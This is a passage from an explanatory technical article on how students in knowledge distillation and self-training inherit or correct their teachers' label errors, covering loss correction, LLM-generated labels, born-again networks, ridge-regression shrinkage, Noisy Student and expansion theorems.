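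Where mislabeled examples fall in feature space also depends on the student, because each network learns its own features. Suppose annotators mislabel most trucks photographed at dusk. A network whose features reflect the lighting will group the dusk trucks together and learn the mistake. If its features ignore the lighting, it will mix them with the daylight trucks, which outnumber them, and correct the mistake.

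### Correcting with a table of error rates

If annotators' errors depended only on the true class, a student could undo them with arithmetic. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) credits this technique, called *loss correction*, to Patrini and colleagues, who published it in 2017. It needs a table of class-to-class error rates. Suppose that annotators sort vehicles into automobiles and trucks, and that a check on a sample gives

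$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows are the true classes and the columns are the labels, with automobiles first. Annotators call 60% of the trucks "automobile", so an ordinary student does the same with all of them. In loss correction, the student still outputs a probability $t$ that the vehicle is a truck, but during training the program first converts this into the probability of seeing the *label* "truck":

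$$0.1\,(1-t) + 0.4\,t = 0.1 + 0.3\,t .$$

It then compares that number with the labels. If a share $s$ of a group of similar vehicles is labeled "truck", the best fit is $t = (s - 0.1)/0.3$. Trucks have $s = 0.4$, which gives $t = 1$, and automobiles have $s = 0.1$, which gives $t = 0$. The student now classifies both correctly, although most trucks in its training data are mislabeled.

In a variant of this example, the error rates vary within each class, but the averages are the same as in the table. Half of the trucks are lorries and half are pick-ups. One automobile in six is a van.

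| Vehicle | True class | Share of "truck" labels | Ordinary student | Corrected student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | truck | 70% | right | right |
| Pick-up | truck | 10% | wrong | wrong |
| Van | automobile | 40% | right | wrong |
| Other automobile | automobile | 4% | right | right |

The table is accurate for each class as a whole but wrong for every kind of vehicle in it. The correction lowers the student's threshold from 50% "truck" labels to 25%. This doesn't help with the pick-ups, which have no more "truck" labels than the average automobile, and the student now misclassifies the vans.

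On the eye photographs, Guan and colleagues added such a table to the network that modelled each doctor separately, and the error rose from 21.86% to 22.76%. This is only limited evidence against tables, because they had no true grades for the training photographs and estimated the table by comparing each doctor with the average opinion. A table made that way cannot contain the errors that most doctors share. They suspected instead that the error rose because the training and test data had different mixes of grades. A simpler version with one reliability score per doctor did slightly worse than the table.

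In *SLaM*, Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023) instead gave each item its own error rate. Their method is for students that learn from a teacher model's pseudo-labels. They observed that a teacher model's errors are "neither random nor adversarial", because they are more common where the model is less confident, and that the right answer is often near the top of the teacher's ranking when it isn't first. A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet put the right class first for 52.8% of the test images and among its first ten for 83.6%.

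For each item $x$, the method estimates the probability $\alpha$ that the teacher's answer is right, and a number $k$ such that the truth is among the teacher's top $k$ answers. If the student gives class $c$ the probability $f_c$, and $c$ is among those $k$ answers, the program replaces $f_c$ with

$$\alpha f_c + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1-f_c}{k-1}$$

and compares the result with the teacher's label. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.7$, a student that is certain of "truck" thus predicts the label "truck" with probability 0.7, much as it would with a table, except that $\alpha$ can differ between a lorry and a pick-up. In tests by Kontonis and colleagues, this consistently improved on earlier methods. It relies on the teacher being less confident where it errs. For a teacher that is confidently wrong about every long message, the estimated $\alpha$ would be close to 1, and the student would train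 on the wrong labels almost unchanged.

### Language models as annotators

Many developers now have a large language model label their texts and then train a smaller, cheaper model on the result. Random errors in these labels would do little harm. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, flipping 20% of the labels in a set of positive and negative reviews lowered the accuracy of three language models by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Flipping 40% lowered it by at least 9 points, and the losses varied widely. The same paper cites a 2022 experiment by Dawei Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an older language model, coped well with synthetic label noise but did substantially worse with realistic noise that depended on the item.

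The errors a language model makes when it labels data are systematic. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (August 2026) examined what happens to such errors in *named-entity recognition*, the task of marking the names of people, places, chemicals and so on in a text. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds, and has a maximum of 100.

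| Data set | Student on clean labels | Student on the language model's labels | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The students scored within about three points of the language model that labelled their data, and well below students of the same design trained on clean labels.

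To see whether individual mistakes carried over, Merdjanovska and colleagues had the language model label the test texts too, and compared its errors with the student's. Of the names that the student missed, 78.9% were at places where the language model had also erred. The share was 81.1% for partial matches, in which the student marked only part of a name or too much of it. It was lower for invented names (63.4%) and for names with the wrong type, such as a company marked as a person (55.1%). This may be because some errors are more consistent than others. If a language model never marks a certain kind of name, or always leaves out titles like "Dr", the student can learn that as a simple rule, whereas a wrong type may often be a one-off guess.

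These shares do not measure copying, because some names are hard for every model, and two models would err at many of the same places even if neither had learned from the other. Chance also produces overlap. If the language model errs on a third of the names, a third of the student's errors would coincide with its errors by chance. Merdjanovska and colleagues do not report how many errors of a student trained on clean labels fall at the same places, which would serve as a control. They also matched errors by place, so the student may have given a different wrong answer from the language model.

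Their other results are better evidence that the labels themselves cause the low scores. On OntoNotes, the student trained on the language model's labels fell 34.5 points short of a perfect score, and the student trained on clean labels fell 18 points short, so clean labels removed roughly half of the shortfall. The same calculation gives about two thirds for NoiseBench, half for BC5CDR and one third for Wikigold. In another experiment, the researchers used the clean labels only to find the words with wrong labels, and left those words out of the training objective. On NoiseBench, a smaller student then came close to its clean-label score. The texts were just as difficult as before, so the wrong labels must have caused most of the drop in score.

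Without clean labels, the program has to estimate which words to leave out. Merdjanovska and colleagues propose ignoring a label when the student disagrees with it and the student's confidence marks the label as suspect, with separate thresholds for different kinds of error. The best variant for each data set raised the smaller student's score by 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, whereas clean labels would have added 11 to 17. The gain is modest partly because the method can reject a label only when the student disagrees with it, so it misses errors that the student has already learned.

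### Students that improved on a language model's labels

Students don't inherit all of their teachers' errors, though. In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, Zhao (2023) had the language model Codex divide sentences into nested phrases, with 50 human-labelled examples available, then trained a student with about one eight-hundredth as many parameters on these pseudo-labels. The student had a higher F1 score than Codex both on sentences from the *Penn Treebank*, a standard collection (77.21 versus 74.51), and on a set of biomedical articles (65.58 versus 62.27).

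Zhao also compared the student's output with its training labels during training. For some sentences, the student's answer was at first more accurate than the label, and further training then pushed it towards the worse label. The student had fitted the better labels first, as networks often do when some labels are randomly flipped, and what it learned from them carried over to sentences that Codex had got wrong. The effect was stronger when the student had more pseudo-labels, as one would expect if it pools information from many sentences.

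Zhao guesses that the student can do this because Codex's errors are arbitrary and follow no pattern across sentences, but the experiments didn't test that directly. Most of the errors evidently remained, since the student's gain of 2.7 points is only about a tenth of the gap between Codex's score and 100. The gain also depended on the student's capacity. With a teacher of 220 million parameters and a student of 60 million, the student scored 73.05, slightly below the teacher's 74.21.

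Zhao used the student's early preferences to improve the labels. After two passes through the data, the program kept the half of the pseudo-labels that agreed best with the student, trained a second student on them, and used that second student to relabel the other half. A final student trained on the combined set reached 78.64.

Asking the language model the same question several times doesn't seem to help much. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 sort questions into six types, such as questions about places or numbers. Single answers were right for 71.07% of the training questions, and a majority vote over five answers was right for 71.06%. GPT-3.5 evidently tends to repeat its mistakes on a given question, at least at the low temperature they used. This is compatible with Zhao's guess about Codex, because a model can make the same mistake every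 time it is asked a given question and still make unrelated mistakes on different questions, like the teacher whose errors depended on a checksum. A student that learns from many questions can correct such errors, even though repeating each question won't reveal them. In this case, the student trained on GPT-3.5's single answers got 81.00% of new questions right, compared with 77.20% for GPT-3.5 itself.

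Xia and colleagues did better by asking GPT-3.5 for all the answers that might be right. It gave 1.7 answers per question on average, and the correct one was among them for 89.09% of the training questions. Training starts with equal weight on every candidate for a question, then gradually shifts weight towards the candidates to which the student gives higher probability, so patterns from other questions help to decide between them. This student got 87.80% of the new questions right.

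The student made the candidates useful. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose from its own candidates, its accuracy on the training questions was 70.95%, no better than with a single answer, while the student's accuracy was 79.73%.

Xia and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified teacher whose errors depend only on the class. A student that learns from the teacher's top two answers can label all of its training items correctly as long as the true label is more common than each false one in the teacher's training data. The same condition decided the outcome for digits and CIFAR images. A student that learns from the top answer alone needs the true label to lead by a wider margin. The theorem doesn't cover errors that vary from item to item, and in practice the benefit differed a lot between tasks. For an encyclopedia's subject categories, a student trained on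 the teacher's candidate answers scored 98.65%, and one trained on human labels scored 98.78%. For customers' questions to a bank, the figures were 75.97% and 93.31%. On the six question types, human labels gave 97.80%, ten points more than candidate answers did, and the candidates for 11% of the training questions did not include the right answer.

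## Networks retrained on their own predictions

The students trained on outputs from Codex and GPT-3.5 were built quite differently from their teachers. A self-distilled student has no more capacity than its teacher and usually gets no new data. If it still outperforms its teacher, the improvement must come from how the labels change when one network learns them and another trains on its predictions.

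### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained a network on labelled images, then started a second network of the same design from new random weights. They trained it on the same images to reproduce the first network's soft labels. The second network could then teach a third, and so on. These are the test errors on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of one design, DenseNet:

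| Parameters | Teacher | Student on soft labels | Student on soft and original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.68% |
| 16 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.93% |
| 22 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.50% |
| 50 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.41% |

All four students beat their teachers, and they did better when trained without the original labels than with them. The size of the gain is less certain. Another student of the smallest teacher, identical to the first except for its random starting weights, had an error of 17.61%, so chance can account for about half of the first student's improvement.

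The gains were also less consistent in other experiments. On CIFAR-10, three of eight students, all large networks, were slightly worse than their teachers. Two language models trained on the Penn Treebank improved only when the student learned from both the original text and the teacher. Later generations added little. For the 16-million-parameter network, the error rates of three successive students were 16.62%, 16.44% and 16.72%.

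Furlanello and colleagues got their lowest errors by averaging the predictions of several generations. However, Pham, Cho and colleagues (*Revisiting Self-Distillation*, 2022) found that on CIFAR-10 this works less well than averaging the predictions of networks of the same kind trained separately from scratch. Presumably successive generations share more of their mistakes than unrelated networks, and averaging cannot remove shared mistakes.

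The teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images, so their top answers there matched the original labels, and any new information for the student had to be in the probabilities. Furlanello and colleagues tested two explanations of how these probabilities help. The first, which goes back to Hinton and colleagues, is that the student learns which wrong classes resemble the right one. The second is that soft labels act as weights, so an image the teacher classifies with 60% confidence influences the student less than one it classifies with 99% confidence.

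To test the first explanation, they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all the classes except its top answer. This keeps the teacher's confidence but destroys the information about which classes resemble each other. The students still beat their teachers, but by 0.38 points on average instead of 0.99. To test the second, they trained students on the original labels and weighted each image by the teacher's confidence. The average gain was only 0.11 points, and the largest network got worse. So on CIFAR-100, most of the benefit seems to come from the information about resemblance, and little from the weighting alone.

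### Fitting the same data twice

*Ridge regression*, a simpler learner than a network, shows what a second round of training does to errors. It predicts a number from a weighted sum of an item's features, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The labels of a training set can be split into components, or *directions*, each a pattern across the items. A direction's strength $s$ measures how much the features vary along that pattern. In the complaints example, wording that recurs in thousands of messages would form a strong direction, and a word that appears in only three would form a weak one.

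Ridge regression multiplies the part of the labels that lies along each direction by

$$a = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}.$$

A student that fits the teacher's predictions with the same penalty multiplies by $a$ again, so $a^2$ of the original label component remains. With $\lambda = 1$:

| Strength $s$ | Left after the teacher's fit | Left after the student's fit | Left after ten fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
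| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.008 | practically 0 |

On average, independent random errors are spread evenly over all the directions. If the true rule lies mainly along the strong directions, the second fit removes a much larger share of the error than of the true rule. It does not remove the random error that falls along a strong direction.

A systematic error can lie entirely along a strong direction. If the student's features clearly register the combination of length and wording, 83% of the length teacher's mistake survives, the same share as for the true rule, so retraining does not help the student tell them apart. Retraining can also destroy true information, because a correct rule about a rare kind of message lies along a weak direction and almost disappears.

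Fitting twice separates strong and weak directions more sharply than fitting once with a larger penalty. A single fit with a penalty of 2.1 leaves 83% of the direction with strength 10, the same as two fits with a penalty of 1. But it leaves 4.5% of the direction with strength 0.1, more than five times as much as the two fits leave.

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses repeated fitting for a broad family of nonlinear functions. It holds the permitted training error fixed instead of the penalty, which makes the shrinkage stronger with every round. Suppose the labels lie along one direction and have size 1, and each fit stops when it is within 0.1 of its targets. The first fit stops at 0.9, and the second, trained on that output, stops at 0.8. Each fit loses 0.1, which is 10% of the first fit's target, half of the ninth's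 and all of the tenth's.

When there are many directions, the weak ones disappear first, so each round of retraining leaves fewer patterns to build the prediction from. Mobahi and colleagues conclude that a few rounds can reduce overfitting, but further rounds make the model so simple that it becomes less accurate. They report experiments with deep networks that were consistent with this.

### More noise, more to gain

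Mobahi and colleagues did not model label noise explicitly. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, did, for a student whose targets mix the teacher's predictions, with weight $w$, and the original labels, with weight $1-w$. In ridge regression, the student then keeps

$$a\,\bigl(1 - w(1-a)\bigr)$$

of each label component. At $w=0$ the student is identical to the teacher, and at $w=1$ this is $a^2$. Raising $w$ from 0 to 1 reduces the variance caused by noisy labels but adds bias, because the true rule shrinks too. The more noise there is, the larger the best value of $w$.

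The best value of $w$ can exceed 1, which makes the weight on the original labels negative. If the teacher predicts 0.7, the label is 1 and $w$ is 1.5, the target is $1.5 \times 0.7 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$, which is further from the label than the teacher's prediction. This makes sense when most of the gap between prediction and label is noise. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, setting $w = 1.1$ completely removes the direction of strength 0.1 and keeps 82% of the direction of strength 10.

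Das and Sanghavi also prove that self-distillation with the best $w$ can beat ridge regression with the best penalty, for instance when the noise is large and the true rule is concentrated in the strong directions. In other cases it brings no improvement.

They then tested image classifiers with three kinds of wrong labels. Random corruption replaces the true class with any other class. Hierarchical corruption replaces it with a related class, so a shark may become a trout but not a hamster. Adversarial corruption replaces it with one of the five classes that a teacher trained on clean labels confuses most with the true one. They trained only the last layer of each network, on top of features learned from ImageNet. The table gives the student's gain over its teacher in percentage points at $w=1$.

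| Data set | Corruption | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | random | −0.04 | 2.51 | 6.14 | 8.54 |
| Caltech-256 | adversarial | −0.04 | 2.32 | 5.08 | 5.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | random | −0.23 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | hierarchical | −0.23 | 1.19 | 2.80 | 4.19 |
| Food-101 | random | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| Food-101 | adversarial | −0.37 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

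The student was slightly worse than its teacher when the labels were clean, but its advantage grew with label noise in every row of the table. Weights above 1 helped further, by amounts that varied widely. When half the Caltech-256 labels were randomly wrong, a weight of 1.5 raised the gain from 8.5 to 10.0 points. On Food-101 with adversarial corruption, the gain hardly changed.

Students corrected even adversarial errors, but this corruption is milder than its name suggests. At a rate of 50%, the true class keeps half of the labels and each of the five false classes gets a tenth. Under hierarchical corruption at the same rate, each of the four related classes gets an eighth. The true label is still by far the most frequent, and the errors depend only on the class, never on the particular image. None of the three kinds of corruption resembles a teacher that is wrong about every member of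 a recognisable group.

Das and Sanghavi also studied classification mathematically, and this part of their work shows how a second fit can undo a memorised label. They assume two classes whose items are all equally similar within a class and have nothing in common across classes. Suppose 40% of the labels are flipped at random. For a very large training set and a moderate penalty, their equations give the following probabilities for an item's true class:

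| | Original label | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled item | 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Flipped item | 0 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The teacher gets the flipped items only narrowly wrong, because the correctly labelled items of the same class raise its output for them from 0 to 0.47. The student trains on 0.47 as the target for such an item, and the same effect raises its own output to 0.57, which is correct. However, the student is less confident about the items whose labels were right. The student does better than the teacher only within a range of noise rates. With less noise the teacher already gets every item right, and with more noise the student fails as well.

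In this idealised setting, the result concerns items in the training set. Under the same equations, the teacher gives a new item, equally similar to the rest of its class, a probability of 0.60 for its true class, so the teacher already classifies it correctly. The second fit here erases memorised labels rather than correcting errors on new items.

### Which behaviour the student takes over

Higher accuracy does not show whether the student became more like its teacher. To find out, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained 4,189 models on images, sounds and text in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. Most of the experiments used self-distillation, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the teacher.

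Each distilled student was compared with two controls. The first was an independent twin of the teacher, which had the same architecture and starting weights but was trained on the items in a different order and without the teacher's outputs. The second was a uniform-target student, trained like the distilled student except that its targets gave every class equal probability instead of using the teacher's soft labels. These targets were soft but carried no information about the item.

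For any model $M$, let $A_{\text{right}}(M)$ be the share of test items on which $M$ gives the teacher's answer, counting only items that the teacher gets right. Let $A_{\text{wrong}}(M)$ be the same share among the items that the teacher gets wrong. The effect of distillation on each is the difference from a control:

$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{right}}(\text{control}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control}).$$

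The subtraction removes the agreement that would have arisen without any distillation, which the comparison of language-model annotators with their students could not do.

Each row of the table shows results for one teacher. The disagreement figures for distilled students are for a weight of 0.9, and the accuracies are the best over the three weights.

| Data | Twin disagrees with teacher | Distilled student disagrees with teacher | Twin's accuracy | Distilled student's accuracy | Uniform-target student's accuracy |
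|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 15.3% | 15.1% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| TinyImageNet, training images randomly distorted | 19.6% | 13.6% | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| SpeechCommands (spoken words) | 14.4% | 11.4% | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| TinyShakespeare (next letter) | 24.6% | 18.2% | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

The student resembled its teacher only slightly more than the twin did in the first two rows, but clearly more in the other three. Yet the uniform-target student was the most accurate in every row but the last, so gains of this size do not require a teacher's knowledge. Mason-Williams and colleagues also cite 2021 work by Stanton and colleagues in which students improved even with randomly initialised teachers.

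This makes the born-again results harder to interpret, because Furlanello and colleagues did not include a uniform-target control. Softer targets alone might have produced part of their gains, but probably not all of them, since shuffling the probabilities of the wrong classes left the targets just as soft and removed more than half of the benefit.

When students came to agree more with their teachers, the increase was mostly on the teachers' mistakes. With ordinary TinyImageNet images, $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ was about 0.2 percentage points at a weight of 0.9. With distorted training images it was about 12 points, far above $\Delta_{\text{right}}$. On TinyShakespeare the largest values were 10 points for mistakes and a little over 2 for correct answers. The pattern persisted when the student was smaller than the teacher, and it was stronger in larger students. Widening a student from a tenth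 of the teacher's width to the full width increased the rise in agreement on correct answers 2.4-fold and the rise on mistakes more than fivefold.

The TinyShakespeare figures need caution because the teacher's guess counts as a mistake whenever it differs from the next letter in the play, which happens about 43% of the time. Often no model could have made a better guess. A student that agrees with its teacher on such a letter may just have learned the most sensible guess, and these students were more accurate than both controls.

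### Does the gradient explain the asymmetry?

Mason-Williams and colleagues explain their finding by the training signal. Let $q_k$ be the student's probability for class $k$, $t_k$ the teacher's, and $y_k$ the original label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others). At temperature 1, the gradient for the student's score $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - (1-w)\,y_k - w\,t_k .$$

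For a wrong class, $y_k$ is 0, so the gradient reduces to $q_k - w\,t_k$. Training therefore pushes the student to give the wrong class some probability whenever the teacher does. The gradient reaches zero when $q_k = (1-w)y_k + w t_k$, the weighted average of the label and the teacher's probability.

This correctly predicts when copying occurs. The teacher trained on ordinary TinyImageNet images typically gave the correct training label a probability of 99.9%, so its soft labels were almost identical to the hard ones and added little information. The teacher trained with distorted images typically gave the correct label about 51%. It was more accurate on test images, and it also passed on far more of its mistakes.

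The formula also fits a deliberate error. The researchers trained a teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", and counted how its students completed "th". When the completion was one of these two words, the twin wrote "tha" 14% of the time and the teacher 61%. Students with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the teacher wrote it 14%, 25% and 56% of the time. "Tha" became more common than "the" only when the teacher's answers dominated the targets, much as a student chooses a false label only once that label is the most frequent one.

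The gradient does not explain why agreement should rise *more* on mistakes, because the teacher's term, $w\,t_k$, has the same form whether class $k$ is right or wrong. It pulls the student towards the teacher's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

A simpler explanation is that agreement on correct answers has less room to rise, because a twin finds most of them by itself. The averages for TinyImageNet with distorted images imply that the twin disagreed with the teacher on at most 15% of the items the teacher got right, but on at least 27% of the items the teacher got wrong. If distillation removed the same fraction of the disagreement in both groups, it would add more percentage points to the agreement on mistakes. The published averages are compatible with this, so the asymmetry in shared answers, though real, does not show that a student preferentially copies its teacher's mistakes.

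At a weight of 0.9, the distilled student and the twin were almost equally accurate (64.2% and 64.0%), although the student repeated many more of the teacher's errors. The same averages imply that roughly a third of the newly shared mistakes replaced right answers and the rest replaced different wrong answers. The student made up for the lost right answers with gains on other items.

### Two kinds of mistake

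Das and Sanghavi found students that corrected errors, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found students that copied them. I don't think these results conflict, because the errors were different. Das and Sanghavi added random errors to the original labels, and the teacher partly averaged these out before the student began training. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the teacher's own errors on test items after it had learned from ordinary labels. The teacher computes these errors from the items, so a student with the same architecture is well equipped to predict them.

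In the shrinkage calculation, a random label error along a direction of strength 0.1 is 9% of its original size in the student's targets and under 1% in the student's predictions. But the student keeps 91% of a mistake in the teacher's predictions along a direction of strength 10. A student that gains 8.5 points on Caltech-256 can therefore still copy most of its teacher's remaining mistakes.

Das and Sanghavi found that students' confidence in the true class varied less among test images of that class than their teachers' did. One would expect this if students mainly drop their teachers' idiosyncratic treatment of individual images and keep the broad patterns.

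On TinyImageNet with distorted images, the distilled student disagreed with its teacher on 13.6% of the test items, and the teacher was wrong on 36.1%. The student therefore repeated the teacher's exact wrong answer on at least 62% of the teacher's mistakes. Given the two accuracies, it can have corrected at most 19%. The twin, which never saw the teacher's answers, must have given the same wrong answer on at least 46% of the teacher's mistakes, so much of what looks like copying comes from the shared data and design. The twin may also have been right on up to 27% of the teacher's mistakes, so some apparent corrections are differences one would find between any two networks trained separately.

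## Noisy Student and the role of neighbouring examples

A self-distilled student is trained only on the images its teacher was trained on. Self-training usually adds new images that the teacher has labelled, and the images it labels wrongly may then be similar to many that it labels correctly. In a well-known example, *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Xie, Luong and colleagues trained a student that set a record on ImageNet.

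Noisy Student's first teacher was EfficientNet-B7, a network with 66 million parameters trained on the labelled ImageNet images. The unlabelled images came from JFT, a collection of about 300 million photographs whose labels the researchers ignored. Many of these photographs show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers kept only those that a small classifier assigned to a class with a confidence above 0.3. They took at most 130,000 images per class and duplicated images in classes that had fewer, for a total of 130 million images, 81 million of them unique.

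The teacher labelled these pictures, and a larger student, EfficientNet-L2 with 480 million parameters, trained on them together with the original labelled images. The student trained with three kinds of noise. *Data augmentation* altered the pictures, for instance by changing their brightness. *Dropout* switched off random units in the network's final layer, and *stochastic depth* skipped whole layers at random. The teacher had labelled unaltered pictures with its full network active. Once trained, the student became the teacher, relabelled the pictures and taught a new student.

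Accuracy was 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% after the first, second and third rounds. The same large network had reached 85.5% when trained on the labelled images alone. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find unusually difficult, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%. The gain from the third round may not come from better labels, because Xie and colleagues also doubled the ratio of pseudo-labelled to labelled images in that round.

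### Why an exact copy learns nothing

Xie and colleagues raise the question of how their student, trained on soft pseudo-labels, could become better than its teacher. A student identical to its teacher would match these labels exactly, so the gradient would be zero and the student would learn nothing more from the unlabelled pictures.

The Noisy Student paper attributes the student's improvement over its teacher to noise. Suppose the teacher recognises a dragonfly in a clean photograph but calls a darkened version of it "bullfrog". An exact copy of the teacher would make the same mistake on the darkened version, but the student is trained on the label from the clean one, "dragonfly". This mismatch produces a nonzero gradient, and the student learns to recognise dragonflies in poor light. Dropout and stochastic depth have a similar effect, because a student with parts of its network missing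 has to match a complete teacher.

To test this, the researchers removed the noise for the unlabelled pictures only. They used EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student and ran a single round of training.

| | 1.3 million unlabelled pictures | 130 million unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without augmentation | 83.6% | 84.6% |
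| Student without any noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noisy student, noisy teacher | 83.7% | 84.4% |

The experiments in the two columns used different kinds of augmentation, so their results are not directly comparable. In the second column, noise accounts for 0.8 points of the student's 1.1-point gain. Xie and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.3 points come from the randomness of training in small batches. Adding noise to the teacher while it labelled the pictures reduced the student's gain by 0.7 points.

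The researchers think it unlikely that noise helped merely by preventing the student from memorising the pseudo-labels in the large unlabelled set. Removing the noise lowered the student's training loss less on the unlabelled pictures than on the labelled ones.

However, noise can also spread wrong answers. If the teacher labels the clean photograph "bullfrog", the student learns to predict "bullfrog" for every altered version of it. To correct that mistake, the student needs similar pictures that the teacher labelled correctly.

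### Neighbours and expansion

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this idea into a theorem. They call two pictures neighbours if slight alterations can make them practically the same. The neighbourhood $\mathcal N(V)$ of a set of pictures $V$ contains all their neighbours, including the pictures themselves. Let $P_i(V)$ be the share of class $i$ that $V$ makes up. The class has *expansion* $c$ for sets up to size $a$ if every set with $P_i(V) \le a$ satisfies

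$$P_i(\mathcal N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

With an expansion of 3, for example, any small set of pictures has a neighbourhood at least three times its size, unless the neighbourhood already covers the whole class.

A small example uses 100 photographs of a dog, taken from evenly spaced directions in a full circle. Each picture's neighbours are the views to its left and right. A teacher labels 85 of the pictures "dog" and 15 "wolf". The student's penalty is one point for every label it contradicts and one point for every pair of neighbours it labels differently. This penalty is a simplified form of the training objective that Wei, Shen and colleagues analyse.

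If the errors are scattered, with at least two correct labels between any two wrong ones, copying an error adds two penalty points, because the picture then disagrees with both of its neighbours, while correcting it adds only one. Answering "dog" for all 100 pictures therefore gives the lowest penalty. If the teacher instead mislabels 15 views in a row, such as all those from behind, copying them creates only two conflicts, one at each end.

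| Wrong labels | Neighbourhood of the mislabelled pictures | Expansion of that set | Cost of copying | Cost of correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 scattered | 45 pictures | 3 | 30 | 15 |
| 15 in a row | 17 pictures | 1.13 | 2 | 15 |

The student therefore corrects all the scattered errors and copies the whole row, although both teachers are 85% accurate.

If the penalty for inconsistency were raised to eight points per conflict, copying the row would add 16 points, and the student would answer "dog" throughout. But if those 15 pictures had really shown wolves, and the two at the ends had happened to look like dogs, the labels and neighbours would have been the same. The heavier penalty would then have replaced correct labels with wrong ones. Wei, Shen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming *separation*, meaning that few pictures have neighbours in another class.

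Their theorem requires that the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class and that all sets up to the size of the largest mislabelled share have an expansion above 3. If $\mu$ measures how often neighbourhoods cross the boundary between classes, the best student satisfies

$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher's error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu .$$

Here $c$ is the smaller of the expansion and one divided by the largest mislabelled share. With $c=6$ and perfectly separated classes, a teacher error of 15% leads to a student error of at most 6%. At $c=3$, the bound does not guarantee any improvement. These conditions cover the worst case, and a student can correct errors even when they are not met, as it does with the scattered errors in the circle.

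The photographs in a real training set are too different from one another to be neighbours in this sense. The theorem assumes expansion among all the pictures that could occur, and relies on the network to generalise between the ones it is trained on. Wei, Shen and colleagues used an image generator to check whether the expansion assumption is plausible. When they searched all the images the generator could produce, they found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away.

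Noisy Student's results suggest that there is little expansion left after the first round. Over three rounds, the error fell from the first teacher's 15.0% to 12.4%, 11.9% and 11.6%, so the rounds removed about 17%, 4% and 3% of the remaining errors. With $c=6$ and separated classes, each round would have removed at least 60%. Many of the surviving mistakes presumably have neighbours that are also misclassified, although some may be ambiguous pictures or errors in ImageNet's labels.

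### A test on film reviews

Expansion is hard to measure in real data. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to do so with film reviews and a very crude teacher. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and leaves the rest unlabelled.

A student that only counts words can reproduce these labels perfectly by giving weight only to those two words, in which case it corrects none of the teacher's errors. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a language model that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. This student could not fit the teacher's labels exactly.

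They treated paraphrases as neighbours. The teacher mislabels a negative review that calls the special effects "incredible", but correctly labels a paraphrase that uses "horrible" instead. Their measure of expansion compares the share of all correctly labelled reviews that a set contains with the share of all mislabelled reviews that have a neighbour in that set. At 0.5, the second share is at least half the first for any large enough set of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right.

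| True class | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Student's error | Predicted upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 37% |

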